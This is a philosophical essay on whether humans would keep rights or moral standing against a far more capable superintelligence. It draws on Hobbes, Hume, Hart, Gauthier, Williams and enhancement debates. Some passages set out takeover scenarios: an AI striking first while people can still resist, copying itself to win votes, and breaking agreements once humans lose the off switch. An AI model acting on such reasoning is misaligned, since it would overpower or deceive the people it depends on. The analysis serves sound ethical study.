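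Arneson makes a similar objection to the Kantian suggestion that what counts is the capacity to set oneself a goal. He describes a creature that sets one goal per decade, to have lunch now, and does so three times in its life. People value the ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated considerations, and that ability comes in degrees. It is therefore hard to ground human rights in an all-or-nothing feature, because such features seem too trivial and the important ones vary.

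Arneson considers several other ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to revere people for their sympathy and love as well as their intellect. A brilliant but ruthless machine would then not outrank us, though one that was both brilliant and kind still might. Another is to treat everyone as equal because people are bad at measuring one another's capacities and prejudiced when they try. He doubts that this is all most people mean by equality. The argument is also weaker when applied to a superintelligence, which might be very good at measuring capacities.

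Arneson finds no solution. He concludes that this failure is some evidence for utilitarianism, which weighs similar interests equally and doesn't need a class of equal persons. But utilitarianism also implies that the town should feed itself to the monster.

The threshold view has a slightly better defense. Some thresholds are reasonable because having more of a capacity adds nothing to the purpose for which we require it. For example, an adult who understands a lease can sign it, and a law professor's signature is no more binding than hers. Nozick bases people's rights on their ability to shape their lives according to some overall conception. As Milburn reads him, rights give people the room they need to make their lives meaningful, and being food for aliens would make a life meaningless. A person needs a certain amount of ability to have a meaningful life, and if a more capable being cages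 her for meat, she loses all of that life, even if the being's own plans are much grander.

That seems a good reason to think a threshold makes sense, though it does not refute the graded view. Arneson could still ask why a much richer life shouldn't have firmer protection. But the graded view is awkward too, because human abilities already differ a great deal, and few people would let a genius have a poor reasoner's organs. To put a superintelligence above us while keeping humans equal, supporters of the graded view must hold that a large enough difference in ability changes a being's status although smaller ones do not. Schwitzgebel allows for that possibility, but nobody has said how large the difference would have to be.

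### The Gorgons and the equality of moral agents

A common suggestion is that moral agency separates beings that may not be used from those that may. *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a post on Speaking of Research, a blog that defends animal experiments, describes visitors to whom our greatest cities look like ant mounds. The Gorgons are curious about biology and are debating whether to do harmful experiments on humans. Critics of animal research use the case as a version of the role-reversal argument.

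The post's answer depends on whether the Gorgons have morals. If they have none, they are like a lion killing a gazelle, and it makes no sense to ask what they would think permissible. If they do have morals, they will understand reciprocity and see that humans understand it too. They should accept that "all moral agents in our universe are created equal" and leave people alone. Mice cannot take part in reciprocal rules, so in the post's view people may treat them differently.

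In the comments, a critic, apparently the philosopher Robert C. Jones, objects that moral agency also comes in degrees. Children acquire it slowly, and chimpanzees may have some of it. The Gorgons might see us as only "proto-moral" and sincerely want to improve their own species by experimenting on us. If status depends on degrees of moral agency, he says, it isn't clear what argument we could offer them, and we might even be wrong to argue.

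The author replies that a quantity can vary and still have a limit, as temperature does at absolute zero. Someone who understands right and wrong and fully controls her own actions has reached the limit, so there can be no super-moral agents. This is hard to accept, because few people fully control their actions and, as Arneson points out, there is no obvious limit to how complicated a moral problem can be. A being that never lost its temper and saw the remote effects of everything it did would be a better moral agent than any of us.

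Still, being better at a practice doesn't normally free anyone from its rules. A grandmaster is far better at chess than a club player, but she can't move twice in a row. If moral agents owe one another certain treatment because they can all understand and follow rules, a Gorgon's skill would make it a more reliable member of the group, but it would still owe the other members that treatment.

The larger problem is that infants cannot follow moral rules, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. The critic says consistency would make them candidates for experiments, in some cases ahead of certain other primates.

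Infants may deserve protection as future moral agents, but that argument doesn't cover someone with a profound lifelong disability. The post responds that moral status doesn't depend only on features of the individual. It argues that we owe a dead child's remains more respect than a rock, though neither has interests, because of what the remains mean to her family. Similarly, people's attachment to a disabled child gives others a reason to treat her differently from a chimpanzee with the same abilities.

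Attachments are real reasons to spare someone, but they are poor protection, because an orphan whom nobody loves would have no such claim. The Gorgons presumably feel no attachment to any human child, so they would spare a child only for her parents' sake, as a guest takes care not to break a host's vase.

Lowering the threshold to the capacity to feel would include infants and nearly all disabled people, but it would also include mice and pigs, which would rule out the practice the threshold was meant to defend. Any threshold based on individual capacities that is high enough to exclude farm animals will also exclude some humans.

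### Whether enhancement could create post-persons

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about enhanced humans. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan considers the fear that drugs or genetic engineering could produce people so superior that they would have a higher moral status than the rest of us. Others call such beings post-persons or supra-persons.

Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than persons. On the most familiar accounts, anyone with a certain capacity, such as the ability to respond to reasons, is a person, so enhanced people with more of that capacity would still be persons like everyone else. He worries more that they might wrongly regard ordinary people as inferiors. They might also build a society so demanding that others could not take a full part in it, and then deny them some rights on the ground of incompetence,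 as adults now do to children.

One argument against the possibility of post-persons is that nothing could be more inviolable than a person. Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) suggests a reply. Most people think it would be permissible to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a large enough number of others. On this view, persons are not absolutely inviolable, so killing some other kind of being could be even harder to justify. If it takes saving a million lives to justify killing a human, it might take saving a billion to justify killing a post-person.

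This explains what a higher status could be, but not whether any being would have it. The status is also fairly mild, because even if sacrificing a supra-person is harder to justify than sacrificing one of us, the supra-person need not have any more right to sacrifice us than we have to sacrifice one another.

David DeGrazia, replying to Buchanan in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-Persons and Moral Status* (2012), thinks that enhancement could produce beings who deserve to be called post-persons. On his account, the implications depend partly on whether moral status is based on respect or on interests. If it is based on respect for persons, one has to decide whether moral status stops rising at a threshold. If it is based on interests, everyone's interests could count equally and a post-person might still have more at stake. For instance, a post-person who died might lose a thousand years of an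 extraordinarily rich life, while a human would lose forty years of a more ordinary one.

Nicholas Agar is the most alarmed of the group. In *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013), he starts from the ranks of moral status we already recognise. Rocks have none, creatures that can only feel have some, and persons have more. He argues that it would be surprising if the ranks happened to stop with us. A mouse can't grasp what gives people their status, so our failure to imagine a higher status is weak evidence that none exists.

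Schwitzgebel describes a similar way that a being could have higher moral standing than humans. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and minds may have features that we are equally unable to conceive. People who think that only pleasure counts, or only rationality, can dismiss an unknown feature as irrelevant, but those who think that several features count have no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

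I find it hard to rule out that a higher being could have some unknown feature that entitles it to use humans, but this possibility is very weak support for claiming that right. We can't infer a right to use people from a property that nobody can describe. The feature might only raise the being's status slightly, or give it heavier duties towards us.

Agar concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons, because if they had a higher status, it could be right to sacrifice ordinary persons for large enough benefits to post-persons. Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), agrees that harming ordinary people might become easier to justify, and he thinks that Buchanan's reply to this worry fails. But he points out that harming post-persons would be harder to justify, so the overall distribution of protection might be no worse than before. That is a serious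 reply if we compare whole populations, though it would probably not satisfy the people who had lost some protection.

It is also strange that a person's status could fall because someone in a laboratory made somebody else smarter, but Nozick's hierarchy doesn't imply this. If humans are in the middle level, they have always been there, and the laboratory would only have produced the first being for whose sake others might sacrifice them.

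### Outranking people and using them at will

People often confuse the claim that a higher being's interests would prevail over conflicting human interests with the claim that it could use humans at will. Agar's worry lies between the two, since he fears that humans would be sacrificed for very large benefits, but not for every whim.

One person's interests can take priority over another's without the other losing their rights. A hospital treats a man with a heart attack before a man with a sprained ankle, but it may not take the second man's heart to save the first. Humans draw a similar distinction for animals, at least in theory. Most people would rescue a child from a burning house before a dog, but nearly all of them would be horrified if someone set fire to the dog for fun.

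A higher being would be entitled to use people at will only if it were free to ignore their interests entirely or almost entirely. Neither higher status nor a greater capacity for happiness is enough to give it that freedom. In the utility monster's town, a resident's 100 units of happiness still count as 100. If the monster would gain only 60 from her death, killing her would be wrong under utilitarianism.

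A steep enough version of the graded view could erase the difference. If each unit of the being's well-being counts ten times as much as a unit of ours, the being could justify taking a life worth 100 units for any gain above 10. If its well-being counts a million times as much, a gain of a thousandth of a unit would be enough, and it could kill someone to avoid a trivial annoyance. It would still have to weigh her interests, but that would give her almost no protection.

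The answer depends largely on whether higher status increases the weight of a being's interests without limit, and on whether side constraints limit what higher beings may do to lower ones. Superiority alone doesn't seem to require unlimited weight. Nozick's doubts about his own slogan, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," suggest that some constraints should protect even cattle. If they do, a being that outranked us could have a stronger claim than ours to the last dose of medicine but still have no right to breed us for our organs.

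The threshold view has a gap of its own, because counting every person as one doesn't settle how many persons there are. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It might be one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no correct answer.

If an AI can copy itself and each copy counts as much as a person, it could win a vote by making enough copies beforehand. A rescuer who had to save the greater number would save a hundred copies and let a family of five drown. A side constraint against using people would still protect the family from being used, because a hundred copies have no more right to someone's kidneys than one does. But the copies could claim a hundred shares of food, land or anything else divided equally per person, and each would be asking only for equal treatment.

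## Whether human rights give reasons only to humans

The graded view and the threshold view both base moral status on what a being can do. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published posthumously in 2006, that people could put human beings first without appealing to anyone's abilities. If he is right, people would still have good reason to side with one another even if a superintelligence surpassed them at everything, but it is less clear that the superintelligence would have any reason to side with them.

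### Important to whom?

Williams begins with the old assumption that human beings have a definite amount of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers on human dignity rated that importance very high. Martin Luther thought people were wretched and fallen, but believed their fall mattered enormously to God. Williams suspects that even Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about our tiny place in a pitiless universe, was assigning humanity a cosmic importance, though a very low one.

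Williams denies that humans can be either important or unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. They do matter from our point of view. He mentions human rights as an example, since certain creatures have them because they are human. People who believe in human rights need only hold that human beings are more important *to us*.

Critics such as Peter Singer call this preference "speciesism" and regard it as a prejudice. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, bases the charge on the principle that we must give equal weight to similar interests. If a pig and a person feel the same pain, someone who counts the person's pain for more has to give a reason.

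Williams answers that "it's a human being" is already a reason. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how clever they are.

Williams doubts that mentioning human abilities would make the reason any stronger. One might say that language, literature and technology count in humans' favour because the world is better for containing them. That brings back the cosmic score, and it isn't obvious that we would win, because insects are a spectacular product of evolution too. Another answer is that we value language and culture. Williams agrees that we do, but we also value human beings, so this answer is no better founded than the reason it was supposed to support.

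In his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger objects that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic scale either. Someone who denies that humans matter more is also judging from a human point of view. Hettinger adds that "creatures with culture matter more" could apply to other species, whereas "humans matter more because they are human" could not. Williams has shown that both sides start from something they care about, but one starting point may still be better than the other. Hopster, for example, thinks intuitions in favour of our own species deserve less trust because they benefit the people who have them, whether or not they are true.

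### Why Williams thinks it is unlike racism

According to Williams, few racists have thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. Some discriminated without giving reasons. When pressed for a justification, racists made claims about intelligence or character, which would at least have been relevant if true. The claims were false, and people believed them because they helped maintain the racist system. Belief in human rights differs because people profess it openly, and it usually doesn't rest on a theory about inferior animals that a critic could refute.

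Williams also points out that victims of racism can speak for themselves and demand a justification. Animals never will, he argues, so the only question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. But a white man who thinks this is the only question about his relations with black people is already prejudiced.

Williams concedes that this difference in structure doesn't prove that the human preference is innocent. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses a reply by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who says that the difference is an accident of history. Savulescu argues that a racist could treat race as a basic reason, and a defender of humanity could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. That is a fair reading, but we would still condemn a man who said that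 he favoured white people and had no further reason, so the lack of a further reason can't be what makes a preference acceptable.

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it consists only in being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. Grau, drawing on the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, replies that the idea of a human being that matters in ethics is much older than genetics, and that people built it up through living together. Diamond's best-known example is that we do not eat our dead. A corpse can't feel or reason, so concern for those abilities doesn't explain why we refuse.

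Savulescu imagines that half the population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. Most people probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species does not matter. Grau replies that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. If Grau is right, the boundary of humanity is less arbitrary than one drawn by counting chromosomes, but also less fixed.

### The visitors from space

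At the end of the essay, Williams imagines creatures from space who are intelligent, live by rules of their own and, unlike the other species humans deal with, can communicate with us.

Williams thinks that if the visitors wanted to eat us, it would be "quite crazy" to debate whether they had a right to. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacked him would be in the right, and that he would also be in the right to strike it down. Stirner said he would be defending "not my right, but myself". Films in which aliens come to destroy humanity are ethically easy for the same reason.

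Williams also imagines visitors who are harder to judge, whose faces seethe with what look like worms but who are kind and want to live closely with us. A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally significant but their appearance is not. Williams asks what we should do if they aim, gently, to make the whole world more disgusting to us.

Next he imagines visitors who are fairly good-looking, very benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence, or too much self-assertion by one species, leads to conflict. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

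Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, as the members of a small nation might if a larger one tried to absorb it. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", an ethical appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams says we already rely on this concept when we give someone special consideration because she is human. We have never needed to spell it out, because no other animal can appeal to its own species in reply.

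The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams points out that such principles wouldn't always favour the collaborators. Perhaps the two species are too different to live together and should agree to leave each other alone. But if they have to live together, the principles may not protect human peculiarities, or even require the visitors to tolerate them.

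Finally, Williams supposes that these fair-minded and far-sighted visitors study our history and decide that humans can't be reformed, and that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are removed. He doesn't say that the visitors would be right, or that people who believe in universal principles would have to agree with them. But if those people were reluctant to agree, they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

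### Singer's and Savulescu's answers

Singer replied in 2009, in a passage Grau quotes, that the right answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing our species. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instinct and accept the verdict.

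Savulescu allows people to fight back, but on grounds of self-interest. He says that even when morality requires someone to give up his life, that person may have most reason not to do his duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether someone who believes in universal principles could *morally* justify resistance. Savulescu also accepts a version of the graded view on which "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He thinks we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

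Singer's answer is more consistent than Savulescu's, and he has stipulated that the visitors are correct. In practice, the claim that a population must disappear for the greater good has usually come from people who wanted its land. But Williams's question also leaves out an answer that many believers in universal principles would give. If those principles include a side constraint against killing innocent people, the visitors would be wrong to remove us even if the universe would be better without us, and people could say so without mentioning their species. Williams might ask whether the constraint was another human prejudice, but his story is much more awkward for utilitarians than for Kantians.

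Williams separately objected to utilitarians who ask what an ideal observer would want, someone who knows of all suffering and cares about it equally. He thought that anyone who felt every creature's pain as vividly as his own would be in an unendurable nightmare, and that we would annihilate the planet if this really guided our actions. Singer and Savulescu reply that they count happiness as well as suffering, so the observer would want to destroy the world only if misery outweighed happiness. Grau doubts that the happiness would much console someone in such torment. He may be right about the observer's feelings, but a man with a severe toothache may briefly wish he were dead even though his life is still worth living.

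### How much species loyalty can justify

Probably the most damaging criticism comes from Jeff McMahan. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, he accepts that a close relationship can give someone a stronger reason to help. A father has more reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's. But it would be absurd to think he has a much weaker reason not to *kill* the stranger's child than his own. McMahan thinks that, similarly, belonging to the same species might give us more reason to help someone, but it can't be the main reason not to kill or torment him. He adds that shared species is a very weak relationship, closer to shared race than to parenthood.

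McMahan was mainly attacking Williams as a defender of meat-eating, which is a little unfair, because Williams says in the essay that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. But the criticism also applies to human rights, since several of the most important ones are rights not to suffer harm. If McMahan is right, my neighbour's right to life is not based mainly on our both being human.

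Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use imagined fires to test how strong a reason loyalty to humanity provides. They think far fewer of us would feel bound to mobilise every resource to save the people in Williams's burning building if those people were permanently unconscious. They also think that a rescuer who could reach either a permanently unconscious human in one room or a kindly extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another, but not both, would have to save the extraterrestrial.

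But if both were persons, they think the rescuer might be allowed to choose the human. The justification would be the history in which humans, and only humans, together developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. This loyalty is much weaker than the one Williams had in mind, and they think it applies only after we have met our stricter duties to all persons. They are not certain it is defensible even then.

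### What a superintelligence would have reason to do

Williams does not discuss AI in the essay, but his argument bears on it. If human rights rest on humans' concern for one another, people may resist a superintelligence without first proving that they deserve to survive. An official who sold his neighbours to it in return for a comfortable life would betray them, and they could accuse him of violating their rights. The accusation would have much less force against the machine, because it isn't human and an appeal to loyalty among humans does not apply to it. On this view, the machine would be more like Stirner's tiger.

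Williams makes only the first half of that inference. He defends species loyalty as an ethical idea, and he sees that another species could use the same idea in its own favour. A superintelligence might therefore be loyal to other AIs. But he never says that the visitors would have no reason to spare us. That step needs a further claim about reasons. As Grau explains, Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from what already motivates them. On that view, whether the visitors had a reason to spare us would depend on their motivations. An AI that cared about suffering could have a reason to spare people, just as humans can have a reason to save whales.

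Kieran Setiya defends a later version of the view in *Humanism* (2018), and it leaves a similar gap. He argues that human beings have rights "against us" that other animals lack, and that humanism respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is an important advantage over views that require reason or moral agency. But "us" means human beings, so even if a superintelligence accepted everything Setiya says about what humans owe one another, that would not settle what it owes them.

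The alternative is to base human rights on traits such as sentience or agency. McMahan's argument could then help protect people. If a man's reason not to kill a stranger doesn't depend on their being related, an AI's reason not to kill a person presumably doesn't depend on their being the same kind of thing. McMahan doesn't draw this conclusion about AI, but it seems to follow. On a graded view like Savulescu's, however, a superintelligence with more of the relevant trait could outrank us, and Williams's collaborators could cite that view as a principle.

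Some defenders of species loyalty try to combine it with duties to other species. In *Slandering Speciesism*, Roger Wertheimer defends the moral importance of human kinship, but says that if some members of another species could contract with us and make claims on us, we would have to recognise all its members as equals. If the same rule bound a superintelligence, it would have to treat every human as an equal, including infants, because some humans can make claims on it. Pugh and colleagues' weak loyalty would also protect people if it applied to AIs as well as humans, because an AI could favour other AIs only after it had met its stricter duties to us.

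People can use different arguments with one another than with a stronger party. Enslaved people planning an escape could rely on loyalty to each other, and they could tell slaveholders that they too were human beings. The second argument would not work on a superintelligence, because it is not human. People would have to appeal to something they shared with it, or at least to something it could recognise as a reason.

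## Whether justice requires rough equality of power

An old tradition in philosophy tries to base justice on self-interest alone, which almost any agent with goals can recognise as a reason. On this view, people accept rules because each of them does better with the rules than without them. If the argument worked for a superintelligence, it would not matter whether the machine felt loyal to humans. But it seems to work only between parties who can hurt or help each other.

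In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon claims that people act justly only because they are "too weak to do otherwise", as the essay *Glaucon's Problem* puts it. He imagines a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. A sufficiently powerful AI could commit similar injustices without hiding, because people would be unable to stop it.

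In philosophy, the circumstances of justice are the conditions under which rules of justice arise or apply. Two of them are moderate scarcity and limited generosity. If there were plenty of everything, or if everyone loved strangers as themselves, nobody would need property. Some accounts add a third condition, rough equality of power, which is the one people would lose if they lived alongside a far more capable agent.

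### Why the weakest can kill the strongest

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the claim that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in the same amount of time. He took people's contentment with their own share of prudence as the best evidence that nature has distributed it fairly.

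At first this equality makes things worse. If two men want the same field, each can reasonably hope to get it and has reason to attack before the other does. This leads to a war of all against all in which nobody can feel safe, "how strong or wise soever he be". People fear death and want a comfortable life, so they all have a motive to stop fighting. Hobbes concludes that a man should give up his liberty to do as he likes to others if they give up theirs. If they won't, he has no reason to, because he would make himself their prey.

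Hobbes saw that if people were not roughly equal in power, the strongest would not need the social contract. In the chapter of *Leviathan* titled "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", he says that people gave up their natural right to rule everyone else because they couldn't enforce it. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason to give it up. Hobbes uses this point to explain God's right to rule and afflict us, which he explicitly bases on God's power rather than on our owing God our existence. He cites Job, who complained that he had done nothing to deserve his suffering and whom God answered by describing His own power.

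A right of this kind is a liberty, so nobody has a duty to respect it. Hobbes says that in the state of war everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". A superintelligence that nobody could successfully resist would therefore be free to use people. They would be free to fight back, since Hobbes also held that no one can give up the right to resist an attack on his life. Stirner similarly held that he and a tiger attacking him would both be in the right.

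People might be able to resist a real system, at least for some years. It might depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, and all of those people would have the same reason to band together. While they could still do it serious damage, it would have a Hobbesian motive to make terms with them, but also one to attack first. Hobbes thought that without a common authority, the most reasonable way to be safe was to master everyone else until there was "no other power great enough to endanger him". A threat that people could not reliably carry out might therefore put them in more danger than no threat at all.

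### Hume's weak creatures

David Hume took up the problem a century later in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he meant mainly the rules about property and promises. He thought these rules existed because they were useful, and that people had no obligation to follow them when the rules had no use. In his examples, a shipwreck survivor may grab any plank without asking who owns it, and a good man who has fallen among ruffians may arm himself with whatever sword is nearest.

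Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never, however badly we provoked them, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us at all. The creatures would have to hand over anything we wanted, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Since using our power would never cause us any inconvenience, rules to restrain it would be as useless as they were on the sinking ship.

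Hume's creatures can reason, so he is not ranking them by moral status in the way that most people rank pigs below humans. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that they can also obey orders, give things up and resent their inferior position. Most versions of the threshold view would place them above the line, but on Hume's account they would still have no rights. By the same reasoning, proving that they were rational would not give people rights against a superintelligence.

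### What people would keep in the creatures' place

According to *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015), Brian Barry commented in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that humans might themselves meet Hume's description if they encountered a species with advanced technology.

People in that position would still have a claim to kindness, in the loose sense that it would be wrong to be cruel to them. If a superintelligence tortured prisoners or kept children in Troog sheds, Hume could call it inhuman but not unjust.

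On Hume's account, people would have no property rights against a superintelligence. A farmer could stay in her valley only until the machine wanted it for solar panels, and she could not demand compensation because the land would never have been hers. Promises would give her little more security, since Hume bases the duty to keep them on the mutual trust they make possible, and a superintelligence would not need to earn her trust. People would also lose their liberty. Hume describes such a relationship as "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", which is close to the slavery and servitude that Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids.

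It is less clear whether they would keep their lives. Killing people for their land is not gentle treatment, but Hume says that animals are plainly in the same situation as the creatures he describes, and nothing in the passage suggests that he thought it wrong to eat animals.

Barry also concluded that justice would be suspended at once even among human beings. This seems too strong. The people under a superintelligence would still be roughly equal to one another, and a rule against stealing a neighbour's blanket would be as useful as before. Hume's example of a starving city under siege suggests that people would no longer owe one another respect for property if the machine left them so little that most of them were going to die anyway.

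Hume's condition is also extreme, because the creatures can *never* make us feel their resentment. Zagorac thinks the boundary of justice can move, because a group that found a way to make its resentment felt could fight to change the rules. People facing AI would move in the opposite direction. They start out clearly protected by justice, because they control the off switch and all the power stations, but they would lose that protection as they lost the ability to do any harm. This could happen without a clear moment of change.

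### How far kindness would go

Hume follows the passage with two human examples. The "great superiority" of Europeans over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine that the Indians were to them as animals are to people. Hume's wording suggests that he thought they were wrong. They then threw off every restraint of justice "and even of humanity", the kindness that was supposed to protect those whom justice left out.

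Hume's other example is women, whom men in many nations have reduced to something like slavery. He thinks that men everywhere are strong enough to keep this up if they stick together, but that women usually break up the alliance through charm and social skill and come to share men's rights. This was much too optimistic, since under English common law a wife's wages still belonged to her husband. But the method he describes doesn't require force, because the weak can win over some of the strong one at a time. People might manage this with several AIs if some of them needed or liked people, but they could not do it with only one.

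Baier thinks women were on Hume's mind throughout the passage. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not make equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposes on women. A natural next question was whether women had any part in making those rules or men had made them for their own convenience.

Zagorac gives several reasons to doubt that what Hume calls humanity can protect the weak. Hume believes that we can sympathise with any creature that feels, but that we mostly act for those close to us, and not very often even for them. In his view, people who help distant strangers are admirable, but it is not a vice to fail to help. Kindness also leaves the inequality in place, and nothing in Hume obliges the strong to remain kind when that means giving up something they want. Zagorac concludes that this protection is better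 than none but not enough.

Her first two reasons are about human nature, which a machine might not share. Developers could conceivably build an AI whose concern for people was wider and steadier than any human's, but they could also fail to give it any. Hume thought that hardly anyone was indifferent to the misery of others, but we can't assume the same of an artificial mind.

Her last two would apply even to a very kind machine. Michael Ridge, whose argument Zagorac reports, imagines travellers on an advanced spaceship who find rational beings on a planet that is about to suffer an ecological disaster. The travellers can take them to another planet where they would live just as well. The inhabitants understand the danger and refuse to go. Since the travellers are bound only by kindness, they move the inhabitants by force, for their own good. Ridge calls Hume's humanity paternalist because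 it serves the interests of the weak as the strong see them. A right to refuse would have let the inhabitants stay, but Hume's creatures don't have one.

A defender of Hume has replied that Hume's creatures would not be wronged, because they cannot feel the "pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. Beings who could feel it would have reason to resent being excluded from justice. This argument would favor humans, who feel that pain acutely. Most adults, for example, dislike having even a kind relative manage their money.

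This reply is hard to reconcile with Hume's text. Hume says that the creatures could never make us feel the *effects* of their resentment, however great the provocation, which implies that they have some resentment. Even if the reply is right about Hume, having a reason to resent being excluded does not by itself give someone a right to be included. Enslaved people had every reason for resentment, and their owners excluded them despite knowing this.

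### Even the strongest must sleep

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its best-known modern form in "Laws and Morals," a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asks what rules people need if they simply want to go on living together. His answer depends on five facts about human beings, all of which could have been different: they are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, they are only somewhat altruistic, their resources are scarce, and their understanding and willpower are limited.

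Approximate equality matters most to Hart. People differ a good deal in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help. "Even the strongest must sleep at times," Hart writes, and they lose their advantage while asleep. So nearly everyone gains from a system of mutual restraint, although keeping to it is sometimes a nuisance.

Enforcing rules also requires rough equality of power. Punishment works because the people who support the law are together stronger than those who defy it. If a few were vastly stronger than everyone else, Hart thought, trying to punish them would fail and would be at least as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of the strong. He saw this already in relations between states, where unequal strength had long kept international law away from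 matters that powerful states considered vital.

A superintelligence would not sleep, and its abilities would far exceed those of people. Its power would depend on what it controlled, but its vulnerability is harder to judge. Hart mentions animals whose shells make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and says that if humans were like that, an obvious reason for forbidding murder would disappear. A program with copies in a dozen countries would have somewhat similar protection, though it would still need electricity.

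A superintelligence would, however, depend on the same limited resources as we do, since computers need energy, metal and space. Scarcity would give it reasons to take what people have, and it could lack the reasons for restraint that, in Hart's account, come from rough equality of power.

Nobody knows how altruistic a superintelligence would be. Hart says that rules against harming others would be unnecessary among angels and impossible among devils who didn't care whether their destruction also harmed themselves, and an AI could resemble either. It would probably understand its long-term interests better than we understand ours, which would help people if restraint served those interests and hurt them if it didn't. People often keep rules out of habit or because they overestimate the chance of getting caught, and a superintelligence would make fewer of these mistakes.

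Hart adds that force alone cannot set up a system of law, because somebody has to cooperate willingly before anyone can coerce the rest. But an AI that controlled enough machines would not need anybody's cooperation.

If there were instead many superintelligences of roughly equal power, they would have all of Hart's reasons to make laws, and those laws might be very good. But Hart warns that a society needs to protect only some of its members. Slaveholders could be morally sensitive to one another while treating slaves as objects. He quotes the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Aunt Sally asks whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck says no, it only killed a black man, and she calls that lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. The Troogs also had laws and kept most of them, so equality among superintelligences would not protect those outside their group.

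### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that morality is rational even for people who care only about their own interests. He relied on the fact that when such people each directly pursue the best result for themselves, they can all end up worse off than they needed to be.

Two neighbours can each raid the other's crops or leave them alone. If neither raids, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, he gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by raiding whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both raid and get 1, when both could have had 3. Gauthier argues that a rational person would instead become a "constrained maximiser", who leaves alone those who can be expected to do the same. In his view, morality is roughly the set of constraints that such people would agree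 on.

Now make one neighbour so strong that the other can neither raid him nor stop him. If he leaves the weaker man's crops alone, he gets 3, and if he takes them, he gets 4. The weaker man gets 3 or nothing. No agreement to leave the crops alone can give the strong neighbour more than the 4 he can simply take, so they have nothing to agree on. The weaker man needs to offer something else that is worth more than 1 to his neighbour. (Whether people could go on finding such things to offer a superintelligence is partly a question for economics.)

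Gauthier softens this a little with a rule that bargainers may not first improve their position by making others worse off than they would have been with no contact. A strong party could not burn down a village and then offer to trade with the survivors on the terms they would now accept. But the rule restrains an agent only in dealings with those it hopes to cooperate with, so it doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer.

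Gauthier accepted that a morality of this kind leaves out animals and some people with severe disabilities. It leaves them out because others would not gain by including them. Eggers, in *Applied Ethics*, calls it a misunderstanding to think they are excluded because they can't sign an agreement, since the agreement is purely hypothetical and doesn't require express consent. So being able to talk, bargain and keep their word would not protect human beings from a superintelligence that had nothing to gain by including them.

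Constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with others disposed to do the same, do well because they can tell often enough who those others are. A superintelligence might be able to tell what people intend when they could not tell what it intends. It could then benefit from their cooperation and break its side of the agreement whenever that served its interests.

The deeper objection is that Gauthier gives the wrong reason for not harming people. On his account, a man who beats a beggar for fun does wrong because he breaks terms he would have been wise to accept. The beggar's pain matters only because it would have affected what the beggar agreed to. A machine that felt nothing would therefore have full protection as long as it had something valuable to trade, while an orphaned baby might have none.

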